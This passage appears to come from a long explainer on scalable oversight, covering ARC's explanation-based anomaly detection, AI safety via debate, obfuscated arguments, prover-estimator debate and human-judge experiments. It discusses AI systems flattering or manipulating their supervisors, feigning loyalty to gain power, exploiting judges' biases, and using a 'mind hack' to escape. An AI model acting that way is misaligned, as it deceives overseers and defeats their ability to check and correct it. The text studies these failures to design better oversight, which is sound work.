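The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The weaker version lets the checker accept explanations for some circuits that lack the property, so an accepted explanation is evidence but not proof. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms, given a further plausible assumption.

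ARC wrote that it might lose faith in the idea that neural networks can be explained in its sense if the conjecture turned out to be false. But even a proof wouldn't show how to find the explanations. It also wouldn't settle when two of Hugh's approvals have the same explanation, and the proposed definition depends on that.

### Experiments and progress by 2026

Christiano suggested several small experiments. In one, a program learns to predict a simple grid world with two sensors. During training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single moving pattern has triggered both. The test is whether an anomaly detector can recognise when two separate patterns produce the same timing. For language models, he suggested trying to tell whether a character in a story gets a fact wrong because the model lacks the fact or because it predicts that the character wouldn't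 know it.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports tests of anomaly detectors on "quirky" language models trained on deliberately altered data. The motivation is close to Hugh's case, because training may teach a model to exploit the effect of flattery on its supervisors without their noticing. Detectors that used the models' internal activity did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. These detectors look for statistically unusual activity, so they are much cruder than a test based on a full explanation.

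ARC has largely set the idea aside. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer could not say even roughly how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could explain it in detail, though many colleagues remained optimistic. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what a model should be aligned to. That question includes how to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, which Winer calls a real technical problem.

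David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. In his series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he predicts that the test would constantly raise false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. He also doubts that it would catch an AI that had been pretending to be loyal. Such an AI cooperates or betrays people depending on which helps it gain power, so it might be acting for its usual reason in both cases.

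Matolcsi also worried about where explanations stop. ARC had expected to accept some patterns as brute facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, and it was unclear why "the model tells the truth" shouldn't count as one too. According to a 2026 reply from inside ARC, ARC now intends to explain everything a program computes and to take only facts about the outside world as given, preferring the simplest facts that will do.

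This division is cleaner, but Hugh is part of the outside world, so an explanation of the model that predicts him could stop at simple facts about what he tends to like. These might include the fact that he likes letters about fathers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is currently working on an earlier step and has launched a public contest to improve its methods for estimating the average output of random networks. Christiano has rejoined ARC as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks good explanations of networks very likely exist, but that finding them is probably impractical. He still believes that explanations would help builders train a machine on the causes of good-looking results, though ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently.

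### When Hugh hears a good argument for the first time

As a definition, the proposal requires a trusted set, a value for ε, and a way to tell whether two approvals have the same explanation, but no list of bad inputs. Building the trusted set takes some human judgement, because someone has to believe that few of Hugh's past approvals came from manipulation. That is easier than judging whether each plan was good, and people can do it before the machine has written anything, just as they can choose a base distribution beforehand.

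This test may reject good plans that succeed in new ways. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and now a robber comes and the AI stops the theft. The diamond is safe for an unusual reason, so the test may flag the rescue just as it would flag a hacked camera. A reader commenting on Christiano's post objected that, in the typical important case, we want a machine to do things for unusual reasons.

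Christiano replies in part that a machine can produce very unusual plans that succeed for the usual reasons. If Hugh approved a bridge because it was cheap and strong, it would pass even if no engineer could have designed it. For some purposes, it may also be enough to flag strange cases for people to review, but that doesn't help when the reviewer would be the judge.

He also suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a thief, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, as they do on a quiet night. A robber has to fool each one separately. The test could therefore accept the clever defence and reject the tampering based on why the sensors agree. A later version of the idea relies on half-finished tampering, which tends to make the sensors disagree. But if the robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, a half-finished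 defence would make them disagree in the same way.

A colleague of Hugh's could act as the second sensor. If the machine's letter mentions Hugh's father and then flatters the colleague, the two approvals have separate causes, which the test can detect. If one misleading argument convinces both of them, their approvals have a common cause, just as they would if the plan were good. The colleague could check the facts independently by visiting the bridge site instead of reading the letter, but no such visit would show how much an endangered species should count against new homes.

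Suppose Hugh has never thought about animal suffering, and the machine gives him a sound argument that it matters. His approval then has a cause that appears nowhere in the trusted set. This cause counts as new if the trusted approvals are explained by "he saw that the plan saved money", but not if they are explained by "he followed an argument and found it convincing". The second explanation would also cover approval produced by a clever fallacy. Changing it to "he followed a sound argument" would exclude the fallacy, but someone would then have to decide which arguments about value are sound, and that is part of the judgement Hugh's approval was supposed to supply.

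### Manipulation by ordinary means

Christiano says that if a robber could somehow keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly say that the robber hadn't stolen it. That seems right for diamonds. The equivalent claim for Hugh is that a machine hasn't manipulated him if it wins his approval the way honest people usually do.

The political persuasion experiments make this hard to accept. People could hardly tell when the AI's claims were false, so they seem to have processed the false claims much as they processed the true ones. Both could therefore pass a test based only on what happened in the reader's mind.

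The builders could extend the explanation beyond Hugh's mind, so that the usual reason becomes "he learned that the bridge was safe, and it was". This would catch lies, since a false claim breaks the link between the bridge and his belief, but it wouldn't catch a letter of only true statements, chosen from thousands because they sway Hugh.

The explanation could go back further and include why the writer chose those statements. If the trusted letters all came from colleagues who wrote down what they thought important, a letter chosen by a search fails because its origin is unusual, even if it is fair and accurate. If some of the trusted letters came from salesmen and lobbyists, picking facts for their effect on Hugh is one of the usual reasons, and the manipulative letter may pass.

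A series of letters could also resemble Read's formula. One letter might make Hugh a little more trusting and another a little more worried about money. Each change would be well within the normal range, but together they could lead him to approve something he would otherwise have refused.

If the test worked perfectly, it would count a plan as good if Hugh approves of it for his usual reasons. This is a reasonable way to keep a machine from exploiting weaknesses in his judgment that rarely mattered before, but it doesn't correct his long-standing faults. If Hugh has always approved of plans that help people at home at the expense of people abroad, a new plan of that kind would pass easily.

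## Two machines arguing before a limited judge

Hugh would be less likely to fall for the letter about fathers and sons if someone pointed out that it contained nothing about whether the bridge would stand. In debate, a second machine does that job. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system is rewarded for winning, so training encourages it to expose flaws in the other's case.

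Both machines see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. The builders need debates only for training. Afterwards they can use the first answer without running a debate, because the machine should have learned to give answers it could defend.

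In the example of the 9,000-page contract with one ruinous clause on page 7,412, one machine, Alice, recommends signing, and the other, Bob, quotes the clause. Alice might reply that a schedule at the back cancels the clause, and Bob might dispute that, until they reach a point the judge can check by reading a paragraph. If Bob reliably finds the clause, Alice loses by recommending the contract. The judge can also hear the opponent's warnings without seeing most of a long proposal, which helps when the proposal itself might mislead its reader.

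The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### How a short exchange can settle a long argument

A debate follows only one line of argument, which Irving and colleagues compare to a single game of Go. Nobody can examine every possible game, but one game between two strong players is good evidence about which opening move was better, and a novice can count the final score.

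To see how far this goes in theory, they replace the judge with a fast computer program H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. A judge working alone answers H(q). A judge who checks evidence from one machine answers

∃x H(q, x)

which is true if some piece of evidence x convinces H. With an opponent, this becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so Alice needs an x that still convinces H after every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another layer. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a debate of moderate length can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one machine's evidence is limited to the class NP, which most theorists believe is smaller.

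Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. She also says how many are in the lower half, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In total, the judge does about a hundred subtractions and one primality test.

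If the judge gets the final test wrong, the wrong side wins, however careful both debaters and the judge were earlier. A human judge might have to decide whether one sentence follows from two others, all about unfamiliar concepts. People might also lose track of a debate of 100 statements even if they could follow any three in a row. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They leave it to experiments to find out whether people are good enough judges, and suggest majority votes and training as possible remedies.

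In the paper's experiment, the judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two programs then each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing three pixels each. The true digit won on 88.9% of the images, even though the lying program could try all nine false digits. The judge's errors on random pixels had been fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on eights and nines, because the lying program's search found that this judge too readily classified images as those digits.

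### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a 2020 test of debate with people in all the roles. Debaters argued about physics problems, and the dishonest side kept finding new tricks. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. The remedy, designed for machines, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate and so can't tell which meaning would be convenient.

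The team found no remedy for what it called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake but not where it is.

Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one range contains a factor. But he would have to factor the number to say which one, and widely used encryption relies on that being infeasible.

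For a simpler calculation, take an argument of 1,000 steps with exactly one wrong step, and suppose neither side has any idea which it is. Bob can honestly say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. Now let a judge check steps at random, starting with even odds that the argument contains such a flaw:

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw, if there is one | Probability of a flaw if every checked step was sound |
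|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 47% |
| 500 | 50% | 33% |
| 900 | 90% | 9% |

A debate checks only one step of an argument. If the rules favour Alice whenever that step is sound, a dishonest Alice wins 999 times in 1,000. If they favour Bob whenever he insists there is a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat every long argument, including the correct ones.

Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify dishonest arguments, but neither length nor an unnatural structure did. Honest arguments also grew long, with many steps that all had to hold. Their structure could be unnatural too, because an honest expert who knows the answer from experience may still have to construct a long explanation that a layperson can check. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single small step to favour the honest side, a requirement the team thought was probably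 unreasonable.

A debater can build such an argument without cryptography. It picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, uses it as support, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater has probably collected several false assumptions, enough to support almost any conclusion, without knowing which ones are false.

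This input overwhelms the opponent as well as the judge. Bob could protect the judge from the contract because he could read all 9,000 pages. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust debate with an argument only if the argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. The debaters can't always avoid the problem by writing everything out. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version a person can check may be far too long for a machine to produce, even when the machine's own reasoning is short.

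### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, now the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument for it into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and how likely they are to fail together. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim, Bob gives new probabilities, and they repeat this until they reach a step that the judge can check.

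Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if Alice correctly names its direction, and loses the same amount otherwise. Nobody knows the truth before the last round, so until then the protocol compares Bob's old probability for a subclaim with the one that Bob's new probabilities imply.

Suppose Alice divides the flawed 1,000-step argument into ten groups of 100. Bob gives each group a 90% chance of being sound and adds that exactly one of them is flawed, which fits Bob's view that the conclusion is false. Alice picks a group and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the group is sound and Bob was off by 0.1 in that direction. One time in ten it is flawed and Bob was off by 0.9 in the other. Alice's average gain is

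0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice could profit only by knowing something about where the flaw is, and the argument works as a trick only because Alice doesn't.

But a dishonest Bob can say the same things about an argument with no flaw. Bob again gives each group 90%, then each subgroup of ten steps 99%, then each single step 99.9%. When the judge confirms the last step, Bob's estimate is off by only a thousandth, although Bob denied a true conclusion from the start.

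The protocol therefore needs honest arguments that small doubts can't overturn, a property the paper calls stability. Suppose 200 of 300 studies correctly find that a drug works. About 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob must give some supporting study at least a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice can challenge that figure.

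Formally, let z be the list of true answers to the q subclaims, and let M be the rule that combines them into a verdict. Let z′ be a random list in which each answer differs from the true one with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε

The drug example has ρ = 4. If an argument is 4-stable at every level, a Bob who denies its conclusion and stays consistent must be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim at the first level, 1/16 at the second, and 1/64 at the third. An error of 1/64 is much easier to exploit than one of 1/1,000.

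Rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the round that exposes Bob outweighs any earlier losses. The theorem for a debate with d levels has two halves. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim, and has a ρ-stable argument, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who holds Alice's average payoff to at most

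P[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small allowance that Bob can shrink by computing more. Frequent lying therefore pays less than honesty, and when both machines play nearly as well as they can, Alice's answers are nearly always correct.

The second half holds only on average over questions, and "moderately" understates the bound on Bob's extra work. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each claim has to be split into only a few. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and its method of constructing one needs the true answers, so training would have to find Bob some other way. The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

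### What stability leaves out

An argument in which every step must hold has ρ = q, because one wrong step makes it fail. No argument can have ρ greater than q, since the verdict can't change unless at least one answer does. Every argument is therefore stable for some ρ, and the condition excludes only those whose ρ is too large to be useful. With ρ = 10 and three levels, training might need about 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, compared with about 64 for ρ = 4.

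This rules out most mathematical proofs in their usual form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for evidence that accumulates, as in much of science. It probably also rules out many of the honest arguments from the 2020 physics debates, which depended on every step in a long series being correct. The protocol solves the obfuscation problem partly by excluding honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones.

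Whether anyone can check an argument for stability without knowing the answer depends on the argument. If every step must hold, we can tell from the argument's form alone that ρ = q. Stability is harder to check when the argument relies on a majority. If only 153 of the 300 studies had correctly found that the drug works, three mistakes would remove the majority and ρ would be 51. To tell this case from the earlier one, someone has to know how many of the studies are right, which is what the debate was supposed to establish.

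The guarantee against dishonest arguments doesn't require a check. If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol withholds the reward, even if her conclusion is true. The builders can also watch Alice's average payoff, which will fall short of the honest level if training hasn't found stable arguments for correct answers. This is an impressive exclusion condition because nobody has to recognise the bad input or know the right answer to the original question, but it assumes that the judge is right about the final step.

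### When the judge is wrong in a regular way

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what a company would have to show before relying on a machine trained by debate. The judge's random mistakes should average out over training, so the company mainly needs evidence that systematic ones are limited. It also needs evidence that any model standing in for the judge makes few systematic errors of its own.

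Trial debates about mathematics could provide some evidence because the answers are known, but judges who do well there might do badly elsewhere. No one knows what level of error would be low enough, either. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence for stability and left that part of the argument blank. They also limited the machine to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluded value judgements, so the argument wouldn't cover a decision about clearing a forest for houses. They don't think the case is strong with current techniques.

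In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looked for rules that tolerate such mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and rewrite the judge's answers to them. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives the worst set Bob could choose. Like a quantilizer's guarantee, this doesn't require knowing which verdicts are wrong.

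But it does require a decision about which questions to count. If the builders count the questions people normally meet, and people get 1% of them wrong, trained debaters may learn to end every debate on a question from that 1%. The builders can instead count the questions that debates end on, which they can observe, but they have no record of how well people answer such strange questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar problem with AI systems that do safety research, because optimisation would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also notes that debate has no good method for combining pieces of evidence that are likely to be wrong together.

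Setting ε is also awkward. Questions about one particular forest are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one of them, and no argument about the forest would survive. Irving suggests estimating ε by comparing judges with larger and more expert teams. Irving also suggests raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little, but this doesn't measure human error.

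Prover-estimator debate is exposed to bias in a different way, because Alice writes the subclaims. Suppose judges find cheerful claims more believable than gloomy ones, and Alice phrases every subclaim cheerfully. If Bob gives accurate probabilities, they will disagree with the judge's final verdict. If he instead predicts the judge's biased answers, his probabilities may be inconsistent from one round to the next, and Alice is rewarded when they are.

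The opponent's incentives are also limited, because Bob gains only by pointing out flaws that the judge will count as flaws. If a plan harms people abroad and Hugh thinks they matter less, Bob gains nothing by mentioning the harm and will learn in training not to mention it. Meta-execution had the same problem with a belief that every copy of Hugh shared.

### Debates before real people

In most experiments the judge lacks something the debaters have, and the results depend a good deal on what it is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2022, short debates about a passage did not make judges more accurate. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't. In that setting, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker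 judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Without a hidden text, later debates didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient substitute for giving the debaters superior intelligence, but it makes the test easy, because the honest side can win by quoting the text. Other positive results may also overstate how well the methods work. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyzed earlier experiments on simple ways of helping people check AI answers and found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

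Judges also have their own opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about COVID-19 on people with strong prior beliefs, who judged 70.1% of the claims correctly. Language models role-playing as people with similar backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly.

Carro and colleagues relied on their judges' lack of expertise rather than on hidden text. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about theirs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

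The improvement was modest, since judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin between the two answers would have risen from 41.3% to 50%. Pooling the verdicts helped more. When groups voted, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Three quarters of the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right, but these made up little more than a quarter of all verdicts.

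Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether manipulative speeches sway human judges. Each of 369 people judged one debate about which suspect was guilty in a detective story that only the debaters had read. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include padding, jargon, fallacies or an early claim designed to anchor the judge's opinion. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The study was too small to show an effect for any one technique.

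The researchers applied the tricks equally to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent person, so the shift did not depend on which side was right. They also kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. This was a small search that used the models as stand-ins for the judge, much like the searches that produced the altered photographs.

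### Can a statement corrupt the judge before the reply?

The opponent in Liu and colleagues' debates never responded to the tricks, because its speeches were the same whether or not the other side used them. A trained opponent could have told the judge that the jargon meant nothing. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of unanswered rhetoric on people, and a good reply might remove some or all of it.

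A reply is no use if the first statement has already ruined the judge's ability to weigh it. Irving and colleagues call this a mind hack. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to do this, so short turns should give Bob time to expose the attempt and win. Builders might also notice that a machine was learning the technique, since it would start to win whenever it spoke first. Irving and colleagues concede that this wouldn't catch a machine whose first successful hack let it escape.

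They also worry about what would keep the system safe. If the machines stay honest throughout training, nobody learns whether debate could withstand a sudden serious attack. Carro and colleagues summarise some recent evidence from training with AI judges. In one 2026 experiment, debate training made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debaters exploited flawed rewards less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback.

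Short turns give less protection against milder influence. "Your late father would have wanted you to approve this" is one sentence, and Hugh may feel its effect even after Bob explains its purpose. An argument that changes Hugh's values is worse, because it also changes how he weighs Bob's objection.

Bob could speak first, while the proposal is still hidden, and warn Hugh not to read the third paragraph. But Hugh can't check the warning without reading the paragraph, and a dishonest Bob could give the same warning about any good proposal.
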